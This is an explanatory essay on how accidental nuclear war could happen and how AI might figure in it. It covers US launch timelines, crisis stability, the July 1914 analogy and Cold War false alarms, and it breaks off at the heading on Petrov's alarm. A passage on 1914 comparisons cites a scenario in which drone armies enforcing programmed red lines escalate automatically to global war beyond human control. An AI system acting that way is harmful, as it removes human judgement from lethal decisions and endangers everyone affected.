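# Accidental nuclear war and artificial intelligence: how a crisis could end in a launch nobody intended

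## What is an unintended nuclear war, and how is a launch decided?

An unintended nuclear war is one that no leader set out to start. It could begin with an accidental or unauthorised launch, or when a government retaliates for an attack that is not happening. It could also grow out of a smaller conflict if one side misjudges how the other will interpret its actions. Nine states possess nuclear weapons, and two of them, the United States and Russia, keep part of their forces ready to fire within minutes, a practice that dates from the Cold War. Militaries are now bringing artificial intelligence (AI) into the systems that watch for missiles and inform the people who would have to respond.

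### Three routes to a war nobody planned

In an accidental or unauthorised launch, the safeguards fail and a weapon fires without any direction from the country's leaders. This could begin with a mistake during an exercise. In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, former missile launch officer Bruce Blair (2019) mentions an exercise in which US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the headquarters that runs American nuclear forces, mistakenly passed on a practice launch order as a real one.

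In the second route, a false warning convinces leaders that missiles are on their way, and they order what they take to be retaliation. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) lists weather, wild animals, a faulty computer chip, and a training tape loaded at the wrong time among the things that operators have mistaken for signs of attack.

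In inadvertent escalation, the third route, one side deliberately does something that the other finds far more threatening than intended. This can happen without any malfunction. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 monograph from the research institute RAND, takes its main example from the political scientist Barry Posen. In the 1980s Posen warned that NATO, in a purely conventional war, would probably attack Soviet air-defence radars and hunt Soviet missile submarines in the Arctic. NATO would have considered these ordinary military operations, but Moscow could have seen them as the start of a nuclear first strike, and a reason to use its weapons while it still could. A non-nuclear case occurred in 1950, when United Nations forces advanced through North Korea, dismissed the possibility of Chinese intervention, and found themselves at war with China.

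Terminology varies between sources. Barrett and colleagues use "inadvertent" for a war that starts from a false warning, whereas the RAND monograph uses it for escalation. The RAND usage is more helpful because it separates a mistake about whether an attack is under way from a mistake about how an adversary will read one's own behaviour.

A person gives the launch order in both the false-warning and escalation routes. *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2019), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), points out that a deliberate launch in response to a false alarm does not fit neatly into either "intentional" or "accidental". This matters in practice because locks, codes and two-person rules can establish that an order is genuine, but not that the reason for it is true.

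It also affects how much comfort to take from history. CNAS, a Washington think tank, argued in 2024 that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few conflicts have ever broken out without policymakers' authorisation. That may well be right, but a president who launched on a false warning would have authorised the war, so the historical record is reassuring mostly about the first route.

### How the United States would decide

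Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons, a power known as sole authority. The National Security Council first wrote it into policy in 1948. The president has no legal duty to consult anyone and may go ahead even if every adviser objects (Knight-Boyle, *All the King's Weapons*, 2025). Officers must refuse an illegal order, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024), doubts about legality would be more likely to lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal.

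A president who raises the idea of a strike unprompted faces no deadline, and officers can ask questions. The decision is harder when the military wakes the president to warn of a possible attack.

Infrared satellites first detect the heat of rocket engines and pass the data to STRATCOM in Omaha, to the Pentagon's command centre, and to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command in Colorado. Barrett and colleagues describe the assessment that follows as a series of conference calls. A report from one sensor system triggers a first conference among the operators. If a second system corroborates the report, they call a threat assessment conference, and if confidence is high they call a missile attack conference that includes the president. The second system matters because it works on different physics, so a radar is unlikely to make the same error as a heat sensor.

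The president then hears a briefing and chooses what to do. A military aide who is always nearby carries a briefcase, the "football", which holds a book of prepared strike options. A former aide compared the simplified version to a breakfast menu. The president can also do nothing or ask for a new plan, though planners would only have time to put together a small strike. To give an order, the president reads out a code from a card called the "biscuit". The code proves the president's identity to the Pentagon but does not unlock any weapons.

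The command centre turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which contains the chosen plan, the launch time, and the codes that unlock the missiles. Launch crews check it against sealed codes in their own safes. For land-based missiles, five crews of two officers control each squadron of fifty, and two crews turning their keys is enough to launch, even if the other six officers refuse. Nobody can recall or disarm the missiles after launch.

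Blair put minutes to these steps for a Russian attack with land-based missiles.

| Minutes after Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | A US satellite detects the missile's exhaust |
| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in an attack |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers contact the president and any advisers they can reach |
| 9–10 | The STRATCOM commander briefs the president on the threat and the options |
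| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles, and warning teams confirm the attack |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–17.5 | The president gives an order and proves their identity |
| 18–20 | The Pentagon formats and transmits the order |
| 20–22 | Crews authenticate the order and prepare to fire |
| 22–27 | US land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to land |
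| 35–40 | US submarines begin to fire |

The time for the decision is what remains after the other steps. If the silos must be empty by minute 27, the five-minute salvo has to start by minute 22. Crews need two minutes before that, and the Pentagon needs about three to identify the president and send the message, so the president must give the order by minute 17. The briefing ends at minute 10, which leaves seven minutes to decide.

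Blair's figures are close to those of the Congressional Research Service, which reports estimates of less than ten minutes. This agreement is some reason not to dismiss his figures as pessimistic, although the National Security Archive describes him as the most persistent and well-informed critic of launching on warning. The lowest estimate, in arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, leaves the president two to three minutes at best, after subtracting the time officers need to rule out a false alarm. Blair's table allows for a similarly short time, because the radar confirmation may not arrive until minute 15, and a president who waited for it would have two minutes left.

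A missile fired from a submarine near the coast may arrive in only about fifteen minutes. The steps in Blair's table take twenty minutes, ten before the president deliberates and ten after, without counting the deliberation itself. Officers would have to compress or skip some of them, and Barrett and colleagues put the decision time in the worst case at effectively zero. American submarines take longer to fire than land-based missiles, which can leave their silos about two minutes after crews receive the order. Lewis, in *Reframing the Nuclear De-Alerting Debate*, gives twelve minutes for submarines, and Knight-Boyle gives about fifteen. The delay matters less for submarines because an attacker cannot easily find them at sea.

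Much less is public about the other nuclear powers. Blair (2007) describes both the American and Russian systems as geared to fire within the 12 to 30 minutes that incoming missiles take to arrive. Barrett and colleagues treat Russian procedures as functionally equivalent to American ones, though they acknowledge some differences. This is a modelling assumption, which weakens any estimate of Russian behaviour that rests on it. Russia told a 2026 treaty conference that its highest military and political leadership exercises strict oversight, but that phrase does not establish whether one person alone can order a launch.

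China has declared that it will never use nuclear weapons first. In principle, its leaders would never have to decide whether to do so, as an American or Russian leader might, although UNIDIR notes that some scholars doubt how firm the commitment is. A no-first-use policy also does not protect against a false warning, because a leader who believed the warning would think the other side had already launched.

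### Why hiding places and time make a crisis safer

The timetable above matters only if a government wants to fire before the incoming warheads land, a practice called launch on warning. Some writers use "launch under attack" for a stricter form of this. For Barrett and colleagues, it means waiting until both satellites and radars have reported. A government can instead "ride out" the attack and retaliate afterwards. This requires a second-strike capability, which means that enough weapons and enough of the command system survive to hit back. Washington is deliberately vague about which it would choose. Hays (2026) writes in *On the Precipice* that American plans contain elements of all these options, so that no attacker can count on any of them.

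Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first. If two countries keep all their missiles in silos and each knows where the other's are, whichever fires first might destroy most of the other's force. Each government then has a reason to fire early, and knowing that its rival has the same reason gives it another. An unclear radar signal becomes very dangerous, because a country that waits for a better one could lose its ability to retaliate.

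When some of the missiles are on submarines, a first strike no longer disarms the other side, so each side has less to gain from striking first and less to fear from waiting. A leader who receives a doubtful warning can wait to see whether anything lands, and many false warnings can be identified if someone has time to check. Reliable information also helps, because a leader who can see that the other side is not preparing to attack has less reason to strike first. Conversely, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that a state which fears for its second-strike capability, for example because a rival's AI might locate its hidden forces, may adopt launch on warning to compensate.

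Analysts disagree about how dangerous launch on warning is in practice. Knight-Boyle argues that silo-based missiles create a "use-it-or-lose-it" mindset that may predispose a president to fire. Defenders of the option reply that nothing compels a president to use it, and that no sensible adviser would read an ambiguous signal as an all-out attack from Russia. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) make the most careful defence in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress required from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research centre. They accept that short deadlines may increase the risk of miscalculation, but would keep the option because an enemy who knows that the silos might be empty has less reason to attack them. They would reduce the pressure in other ways, such as earlier warning, better-rehearsed advisers and forces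 that are harder to destroy.

The disagreement is largely about whether a president would feel able to wait. In theory, American submarines make waiting possible because they could survive an attack and retaliate. Dumbacher points out in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that presidents need not rely on launching under attack. But surviving submarines are of little use if nobody can send them orders. Chambers and colleagues regard an attack aimed at the national leadership as the most worrying threat to decision time. A president who expected to be killed or cut off within minutes would feel pressure to decide before then, even if the submarines could still retaliate later.

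### What "automation" means in this setting

People arguing about machines and nuclear weapons often treat several different kinds of software as one. The oldest kind is fixed-rule automation, which follows rules that engineers wrote in advance. For example, a rule might sound the alarm if a satellite and a radar both report a missile on the same path. Such a system always responds to the same inputs in the same way, and after an error engineers can usually find the rule or component at fault.

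A machine-learned classifier learns from examples instead of following a written rule. Engineers give a program many labelled examples, such as heat signatures from rocket launches and from sunlit clouds, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until it sorts them correctly. It then assigns new signals to one category or the other, often with a confidence score. It may pick up patterns that no engineer would have thought to specify, but people may not be able to tell why it reached a given result. Its performance also depends on the examples, and there are no real nuclear attacks on which to train a warning system. Dumbacher considers good training data a notable challenge.

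A decision-support system is software that gathers, ranks or interprets information, or proposes options, for a human who decides. The term covers any software that does this job, whatever technique it uses, including a plain map display, a classifier, or a large language model (an AI system trained on text that answers in words). A classifier returns a label and a score, while a language model can recommend a course of action and give fluent reasons for it. Those reasons may be unsound, and Su and colleagues point out that there have been very few nuclear crises from which any system could learn. Any of these kinds of software could support decisions, but that doesn't establish which of them armed forces actually use, or where.

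The other distinction is how much control a person has over the system. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* draws on a 2012 Pentagon definition. A human is in the loop if the system cannot act until a person selects the target and authorises the attack. A human is on the loop if the system can act without permission but a person can step in to stop it. A human is out of the loop if the system acts with no person involved. A missile force that would fire in ten minutes unless an officer cancelled the launch would have a human on the loop.

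People are involved at every stage of the American procedure, from the first assessment to the turning of the keys, and several nuclear-armed states have pledged to keep human control over the decision to launch. But the people involved may still have little room for judgement. Blair, who knew the work first-hand, described the decision process as largely "quasi-automatic" and called it "going to war by checklist". He was describing how people followed procedures, years before there were proposals to give them language models.

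## Did the Sarajevo assassination start a war that nobody wanted?

The First World War is the best-known example of a war that supposedly began by accident. In the summer of 1914, the murder of an Austrian archduke led within 37 days to a war among five great powers. For decades, popular histories said that politicians lost control and could not stop the armies' plans. Many historians now think the leaders understood the risk and accepted it. The dispute matters for nuclear weapons because much crisis theory rests on the older account. *Crisis Instability and Preemption* (Gavin, 2017) lists inadvertent escalation, misperception and pre-emptive war among the ideas that draw heavily on July 1914.

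### From the murder to the war

On 28 June Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, visited Sarajevo, the capital of Bosnia, which the empire had annexed in 1908. Several young men from a secret Serb nationalist network were waiting along his route. One threw a bomb, which missed the archduke and wounded people in and around another car. After a reception at the town hall, Franz Ferdinand decided to visit a wounded officer in hospital. His staff changed the route but nobody told the driver, who took the original turning. When an officer shouted at him, he stopped a few steps from another conspirator, Gavrilo Princip, who shot the archduke and his wife Sophie. If the driver had known about the new route, the couple might well have left the city alive.

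Senior Serbian officials, including the head of intelligence, had knowingly helped the plot. In Vienna the chief of the general staff, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, wanted to crush Serbia, while the Hungarian prime minister, István Tisza, wanted to avoid a war. On 5 and 6 July the German Kaiser, Wilhelm II, and his chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, promised to support Austria-Hungary even if Russia intervened, a promise historians call the "blank cheque". The German and Austro-Hungarian governments both hoped to keep the fighting in the Balkans.

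Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum on 23 July. It gave Serbia 48 hours to reply and set terms that its drafters expected Serbia to refuse. Serbia accepted most of them, but Austria-Hungary declared war on 28 July, the same day Wilhelm read the Serbian reply and decided it removed every reason for war.

Russia regarded itself as Serbia's protector, and on 24 and 25 July its ministers agreed to support Serbia and quietly begin military preparations. Uvarov (2025), in *Dangers of a self-fulfilling prophecy*, describes how the Russian government first considered a partial mobilisation to pressure Austria-Hungary, until the generals convinced Tsar Nicholas II that anything less than full mobilisation would leave the empire exposed if Germany joined in. Nicholas approved the full order on 29 July, withdrew it that evening after a telegram from Wilhelm, and approved it again on 30 July. Germany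 demanded that Russia stop, received no satisfactory answer, and declared war on Russia on 1 August and on France on 3 August. German troops invaded Belgium the next day, and Britain declared war on Germany.

On the afternoon of 1 August, the German ambassador in London telegraphed that Britain might guarantee French neutrality, which seemed to offer Germany a way out of war in the west. Wilhelm told Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, to send the whole army east against Russia instead. Moltke replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men. Wilhelm nevertheless held up the advance into Luxembourg for a few hours, until London made clear that there was no such offer.

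### How mobilisation tied the decisions together

Continental armies kept only part of their strength in uniform in peacetime. To mobilise, a government called up its reservists, equipped them, and sent them to the frontier by rail on timetables that fixed each unit's movements in advance. The trains had to run in sequence, so a change to one part of the plan could disrupt the rest. Russian generals disliked partial mobilisation because they had no good plan for it and feared it would disrupt full mobilisation if they needed that later.

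Germany faced possible enemies on both sides. Its war plan, which grew out of the work of an earlier chief of staff, Alfred von Schlieffen, relied on Russia being slow to prepare. Most of the army would defeat France first and then travel east by rail before the Russians were ready. Each day of Russian preparation therefore left Germany less time to defeat France. The plan also meant that a war with Russia over Serbia would begin with an attack on France, Russia's ally.

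Russia could, at least in principle, mobilise and keep its army behind the frontier, but Germany's plan required troops to enter Belgium and seize the fortress city of Liège within days. German mobilisation therefore led almost directly to fighting, and the invasion of Belgium gave Britain a reason to join. Gavin calls the plans interlocking because once one country had sent its army to the frontier, the others had to follow or risk defeat. He also notes that the German plan was an open secret, which makes it harder to argue that its consequences surprised anyone.

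### The case for a loss of control

The British historian A. J. P. Taylor gave this account its best-known name in his 1969 book *War by Timetable*. Taylor argued that the governments had built their mobilisation plans to deter one another or to win quickly, and that in the crisis these plans left them no room to bargain. Barbara Tuchman had told a similar story in *The Guns of August* (1962), in which heads of state try to draw back at the last moment but military schedules force them to go on.

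In his discussion of crisis stability in *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that an advantage in moving first can push both sides towards war. He used the railway armies of 1914 as one example, though he was chiefly concerned with nuclear missiles.

Political scientists later asked why generals believed so strongly in moving first. Van Evera (1984) argued in *The Cult of the Offensive* that European armies had convinced themselves that attackers would win, although machine guns, barbed wire and railways all favoured the defender. The French general Ferdinand Foch claimed to prove mathematically that better rifles helped the attacker. If two thousand men attack one thousand and each man fires once a minute, the attackers fire a thousand more bullets a minute than the defenders. If each man fires ten times a minute, their lead grows to ten thousand. But the ratio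 is still two to one, and the calculation ignores trenches. Jack Snyder, who studied the same war plans, attributed the bias to the general staffs, which gained prestige and independence from offensive plans.

Van Evera also argued that the incentive to move first depends on whether a side can mobilise or attack in secret, how far that would shift the balance of forces, and how much territory the shift would let it take or hold. If any of these conditions is absent, the incentive disappears. In 1914 generals thought that secrecy was possible and that the gains in forces and territory would be considerable, so their governments concealed preparations and shortened diplomacy.

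President John F. Kennedy read Tuchman's book in 1962 and urged his advisers to read it. During the Cuban missile crisis that October, according to his brother Robert's memoir, he said he did not want anyone to write a comparable book called "The Missiles of October". The essay *The Great War*, in The National Interest, describes Tuchman's interpretation as mistaken but of considerable value in that crisis. Both judgements can be right, because a president who believes he could lose control of events may give his opponent more time, whether or not leaders lost control in 1914.

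### The case that leaders knew what they were risking

The West German historian Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that Germany had used the murders to start a war it wanted. He even dated the decision to a meeting between the Kaiser and his military chiefs in December 1912. Almost no historian still accepts this, and Marc Trachtenberg points out in the opening essay of *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017) that Fischer eventually denied having said it. Germany had made few economic preparations for a long war and was spending about 3.5 percent of its national income on its armed forces. Moltke had predicted in 1905 that a war with France alone would exhaust both countries.

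Much better evidence supports the weaker claim that German leaders accepted war in 1914 because they expected to be worse off later. Russia was building up its army and railways, and German generals thought they might still avoid defeat if war came then, but not if it came two or three years later. Bethmann later admitted that "in a certain sense it was a preventive war", meaning a war fought early to avoid a harder one.

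In "The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914" (1990–91), Trachtenberg disputed the timetable story, arguing that political leaders understood that general mobilisation would mean war and made their decisions with that knowledge. Russian ministers' efforts to keep their preparations secret in late July support this, since they would hardly have hidden them if they had thought them harmless. On 29 July the foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, falsely assured the German ambassador that Russia was taking no steps against Germany.

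A civilian leader could still change course that same evening. Bethmann had supported Austria-Hungary for weeks, partly because he thought Russia was bluffing. When he learned on 29 July that Russia had ordered a partial mobilisation, he reversed himself and, at about three the next morning, demanded that Vienna accept a negotiated settlement. Meanwhile, Britain's foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, was offering to obtain satisfaction for Austria through mediation. Russia's general mobilisation then ended any real chance of talks.

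Trachtenberg accepts as "largely correct" the older account's claim that mobilisation cut short a negotiation that might have succeeded. But he adds that the negotiation was taking place only because war had become a real danger. Russia's preparations had frightened Bethmann into diplomacy, but further preparations then made it impossible. The military measures were therefore part of the bargaining, and the governments that ordered them knew they were taking a risk.

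Keir Lieber goes further in *The New History of World War I* (2007), arguing that German leaders provoked the war to dominate the continent and expected it to be long and bloody. In his account, they did not lose control of events or attack for fear that their enemies would move first. If he is right, 1914 is a poor example of the theory that Schelling and Van Evera built on it. Snyder disputed Lieber's conclusions in an exchange, *Defensive Realism and the "New" History of World War I* (Snyder and Lieber, 2008).

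Trachtenberg's critics in the 2017 debate also blame Germany more than he does. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that Germany alone preferred a continental war to a limited punishment of Serbia, so the order in which countries mobilised hardly matters. Trachtenberg had found similar thinking elsewhere. On 30 July, for example, the French army's second-ranking officer wrote that France would never have a better strategic opportunity for war. The historian Stephen Schuker replies that in France and Russia such ideas were largely confined to the military, which had little political power. The disagreement is now mostly about how much Germany wanted a large war, and none of the three thinks that timetables alone can explain why the war began.

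Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) falls between the two accounts. In Clark's account, leaders made real choices but had little idea how those choices would combine. He is severe about Serbia's nationalism and Russia's early military measures. The book's title has encouraged a cruder reading. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Rethinking the "Lessons" of the First World War* (2018) lists the belief that the leaders of 1914 were unusually incompetent among the lessons commentators like to draw, and warns that people tend to find in history what they already believe.

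Jack Levy also leaves room for both choice and chance. His earlier work distinguished three possible wars: a local war against Serbia, a continental war, and a world war with Britain among Germany's enemies. German leaders favoured the first and would accept the second, but wanted to avoid the third. In *The Great "What If" of World War I*, Levy and Mulligan (2026) ask why the great powers went to war in 1914 but not during the Balkan crises of 1912 and 1913. They explain this mainly by changes in power and alliances, but they also give the assassination a critical role. Franz Ferdinand had opposed war with Serbia in those earlier crises, so his death removed a restraining voice and gave Conrad a cause for war.

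Austria-Hungary wanted a war against Serbia, and Germany was prepared to risk a larger one, so "a war that nobody wanted" is too generous a description. It is more plausible that no government would have chosen the four-year world war that followed if it had known what was coming.

### Who compares 1914 with AI

Comparisons with 1914 are common again. In September 2025, European officials warned of a "Franz Ferdinand moment" in the war in Ukraine, which prompted Uvarov's article. The historian Odd Arne Westad argues in a new book that today's world resembles the years before 1914 more than the Cold War, according to the Asian Century Institute's *2026 looks awfully like 1914* (2026). Writers on AI also use the comparison, though less often and not always to make the same point.

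One version is about overconfidence. *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war*, a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, argues that new technology tempts leaders to believe they can win quickly. Its example from 1914 is Germany, whose leaders supposedly thought their railways and industry gave them a formula for rapid conquest. The author fears that an apparent lead in AI could have the same effect. The warning may be sound, and the commentary also cites Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, among other examples. But 1914 is one of its weaker examples, because Moltke was pessimistic and, in Lieber's view, German leaders expected a long war.

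In another version, the war followed from plans that executed automatically. The blogger robertsdavidn, in *AI: Experts, Experts Everywhere*, likens mobilisation to a software program and describes Germany as a prisoner of its own plans once Russia had mobilised. This is Taylor's argument in modern terms. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contains a scenario that would fit this argument better than 1914 does. Armies of drones enforce "red lines" set by their programmers, and each automatic response crosses another line until the war is global, with nobody able to do what Bethmann did on 30 July.

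*War and Peace (WarAgent)* (2023) describes a simulation of the 1914 crisis in which language models played the countries. When the researchers removed the triggering event, the countries prepared for war but did not fight. When they substituted a naval incident between Britain and Germany, it could lead to a string of declarations of war, but two of the runs ended without any, even though some countries had mobilised. The pattern fits Levy and Mulligan's view that the trigger mattered, but it is weak evidence, because language models are trained on the same histories that are in dispute, and a few runs cannot show how often a crisis would have ended in war.

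*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), one of the best-known surveys of AI dangers, makes its case about automated retaliation without citing the outbreak of war in 1914. It relies on a 1983 Soviet false alarm and a 2010 stock-market crash in which trading programs reacted to one another. Both are closer to the feared event than 1914 is, because a machine was at fault in each.

### How much of the comparison holds

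Before Sarajevo, Europe had come through two dangerous crises over Morocco, another over Bosnia and two Balkan wars without a war between the great powers. Tension alone had not started one, and a murder would not have started one between states with no quarrel. Whichever historians are right about 1914, tension also matters in a nuclear crisis, because a leader who already expects a missile attack is more likely to believe a warning of one. But the archduke really was dead, and governments had weeks to decide what his death meant, whereas a false warning gives leaders a few minutes to respond to an attack that has not happened.

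The comparison is weakest on prepared plans, the part people repeat most often. If Trachtenberg is right, the plans did not take the decision away from the leaders. Nicholas cancelled a general mobilisation for a day, and Wilhelm stopped an advance that had already begun. The essay collection *War Planning 1914* describes planning before 1914 as continuous and often disorderly, with anxious participants improvising major changes at the last minute. Even Moltke's famous refusal to send the army east instead partly reflected an earlier choice, because in 1913 his staff had stopped updating its separate plan for an eastern war. The general in charge of the railways later wrote a book to show that he could have moved four of the seven armies east by mid-August.

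The events of 1914 still support a more modest claim, that leaders in a hurry choose from what planners have already prepared. Wilhelm had one plan, and an American president would have little beyond the prepared strike options. Software could help by drafting alternatives faster, if somebody has time to examine them.

Leaders had much more time in 1914 than they would have in a nuclear crisis. The governments had five weeks, with days between the final decisions, while a president would have about seven minutes by Blair's timetable. However, waiting may also be less dangerous today. German generals believed that a few lost days could lose them the war, whereas a state with a secure second-strike capability has much less to gain, by Van Evera's test, from moving first. Trachtenberg accepts that Germany had reason to act before Russian mobilisation had gone too far, so his argument is compatible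 with the claim about time pressure, but Lieber's is not.

Gavin, who tests the comparison between railways and cyber weapons, thinks that better institutions might have contained the crisis without resolving the rivalries behind it. Railways had sped up armies, but governments had no better means than before of sharing information or consulting one another, and they often did not know what their own allies or generals were planning. Gavin also warns against blaming technology too much, because political conflict drove the powers to war in 1914.

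Of the parallels with 1914, misread intentions are the one that newer histories support best. Berlin took Russian firmness for a bluff. Russia's war minister, Vladimir Sukhomlinov, took a hard line in official meetings while privately trying to let Sazonov know how weak the army was. Historians still cannot say what settlement Sazonov would have accepted. Software may make such misreadings more likely, because a rival can count railway lines and troop trains but cannot easily see what a program can do or how its owner intends to use it. Gavin makes this point about cyber weapons, and it applies equally to military AI.

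Better detection might not have helped. The German army had good intelligence on Russia's secret preparations in the last week of July, and the reports led its generals to press harder for action. A system that tracked every Russian train would have strengthened Moltke's case for moving at once, without giving Bethmann any idea of what Sazonov would settle for.

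## How close did false alarms and accidents come to nuclear war?

No false alarm or accident has ever led to a nuclear launch. People who study near misses, which are incidents that might have led to nuclear use but did not, disagree about whether safeguards or luck prevented it. Popular accounts of these incidents are often unreliable. Officers doubted some of the famous alarms almost from the start, and historians still dispute what happened in others.

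### A submarine and a lost spy plane

In October 1962 the Soviet Union sent four submarines towards Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. On 27 October, the most dangerous day of the missile crisis, American destroyers found one of them, B-59, and dropped practice depth charges to signal it to surface. The US Navy did not know about the nuclear torpedo, as Burr and Blanton (2002) point out in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis*.

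In the usual account, B-59 was still underwater when its captain, Valentin Savitsky, mistook the charges for an attack and ordered the crew to ready the nuclear torpedo. The political officer agreed, but Vasily Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine brigade, refused and is credited with preventing a nuclear war.

In 2022 the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that collects declassified documents, published evidence that describes a different scene. It includes Arkhipov's only known public account, a talk he gave in Moscow in 1997. The submarine's batteries had run down and it had already surfaced, at night. Savitsky and Arkhipov climbed to the conning tower, where American aircraft flew 20 to 30 metres above them, dazzled them with searchlights and fired cannon past the boat. Ryurik Ketov, another of the submarine commanders, said in 2012 that Savitsky thought war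 had begun and called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo. But a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, realised that the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him down. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

This evidence is thin. Arkhipov avoided the subject of the nuclear torpedo and did not mention his own part, saying only that after a couple of minutes it became clear that nobody was attacking. Ketov was on a different submarine, and the B-59 crew members who confirmed the order had not been on the tower. The commanders' December 1962 draft report does not mention it. The Archive infers that they meant to keep it secret, which is plausible, but they may also have had less to hide than later accounts suggest. Savitsky probably did give some such order in a panic, but it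 is much less certain how close the crew came to firing. Nobody in Moscow or Washington knew about it at the time, so they could not have intervened.

On the same day, Captain Charles Maultsby was flying a U-2 spy plane from Alaska to the North Pole to collect air samples. The northern lights interfered with his navigation by the stars, and he strayed about 300 miles into Soviet airspace over eastern Siberia. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him. The Americans sent fighters to escort him home, and these carried nuclear air-to-air missiles that the pilots could fire by themselves. The two groups never met, and Maultsby got back to Alaska more than ten hours after he had left. Both leaders learned of this incident within a day, unlike the events on B-59. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, wrote to Kennedy that Soviet forces could easily have taken the intruder for a nuclear bomber.

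### How often the American system reported an attack

The best official figures on false warnings come from *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, in which two senators, Hart and Goldwater (1980), counted the conferences that officers at NORAD and the other command posts held to assess signals. Other heat sources can look like a rocket engine to a satellite, and engineers cannot filter them all out without the risk of missing a real launch.

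| Type of conference | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine missile display conference | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display conference on a possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment conference | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack conference, which includes the president | 0 | 0 |

Officers therefore had to consider a possible attack almost twice a week. They settled nearly all of these cases at the first stage. NORAD also thought that faulty computers or communications equipment sent false data two or three times a year, but it had kept no records of these errors before June 1980.

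Real objects prompted two of the four threat assessment conferences. On 3 October 1979, a radar misidentified a falling rocket body as a missile from a submarine off Oregon. William Odom, military assistant to the president's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, took the call at four in the morning. He wrote that it had made him wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). In March 1980, the Soviet Union fired submarine missiles during a training exercise, and the projected path of one covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) that the conference ended after five minutes, when officers had established that the missiles were landing in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

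### The training tape and the 46-cent chip

The other two conferences followed computer failures. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed a massive Soviet attack. The National Security Archive puts it at 1,400 missiles. The attack looked convincing because it came from a realistic simulation.

According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD was running a simulation to test its computers when the data somehow crossed into the live warning display. Most accounts instead blame a technician who loaded a training tape by mistake, which the Archive calls a distortion. NORAD's commander later wrote that he was not sure whether a person, a computer or both had been at fault. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but the request failed for lack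 of funds.

NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. After six minutes, satellite data had still not confirmed any missiles and the leaders decided against retaliation, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group that favours arms control. The group's *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that radars had not detected any missiles either, and that officers were sceptical from the start because relations with Moscow were fairly calm. NORAD officers later told Senator Hart that they had almost immediately thought an error very probable. Nobody told President Jimmy Carter or his defence secretary, Harold Brown, until it was over.

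The false alarms of 1980 came from test messages that NORAD constantly sent to the other command posts to check that its lines to them were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in the spaces for the number of missiles. When a 46-cent chip failed, it changed some of the zeros to twos.

In the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Defense Secretary Harold Brown described to President Carter three false alarms caused by a computer fault. On 28 May, a display at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and nobody acted. On 3 June it showed two missiles and then 200, and in less than two minutes SAC had ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. Twelve minutes after the first false display, the Pentagon's screen also began showing missiles. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off, and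 the alert lasted 33 minutes. The fault came back on 6 June, and SAC's bomber crews started their engines again, this time for 17 minutes.

The false numbers never appeared on NORAD's own screens. Officers at the other command posts could compare them with direct readings from the satellites and some of the radars, which showed no attack. The numbers also jumped about in a way that no real attack would. Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts had recognised the error within minutes, and concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war. Brown agreed that the human safeguards had worked, but told Carter that he considered the situation "very serious". He also worried that after so many false alarms somebody might ignore a real warning.

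Robert Gates, who later became CIA director, describes one of these alarms in his memoirs. Odom woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way, then rang again to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when Odom rang a third time to say that no other system had seen anything. Gates blames the exercise tape, so the Archive's 2012 account places the call in November 1979. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. The details favour Kimball's date, because the June alarm began at 2:26 a.m. and 2,200 resembles the numbers that the faulty chip produced. If Kimball is right, Brzezinski may have gone on believing in the attack for some time after the command posts had stopped believing in it.

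### Petrov's alarm

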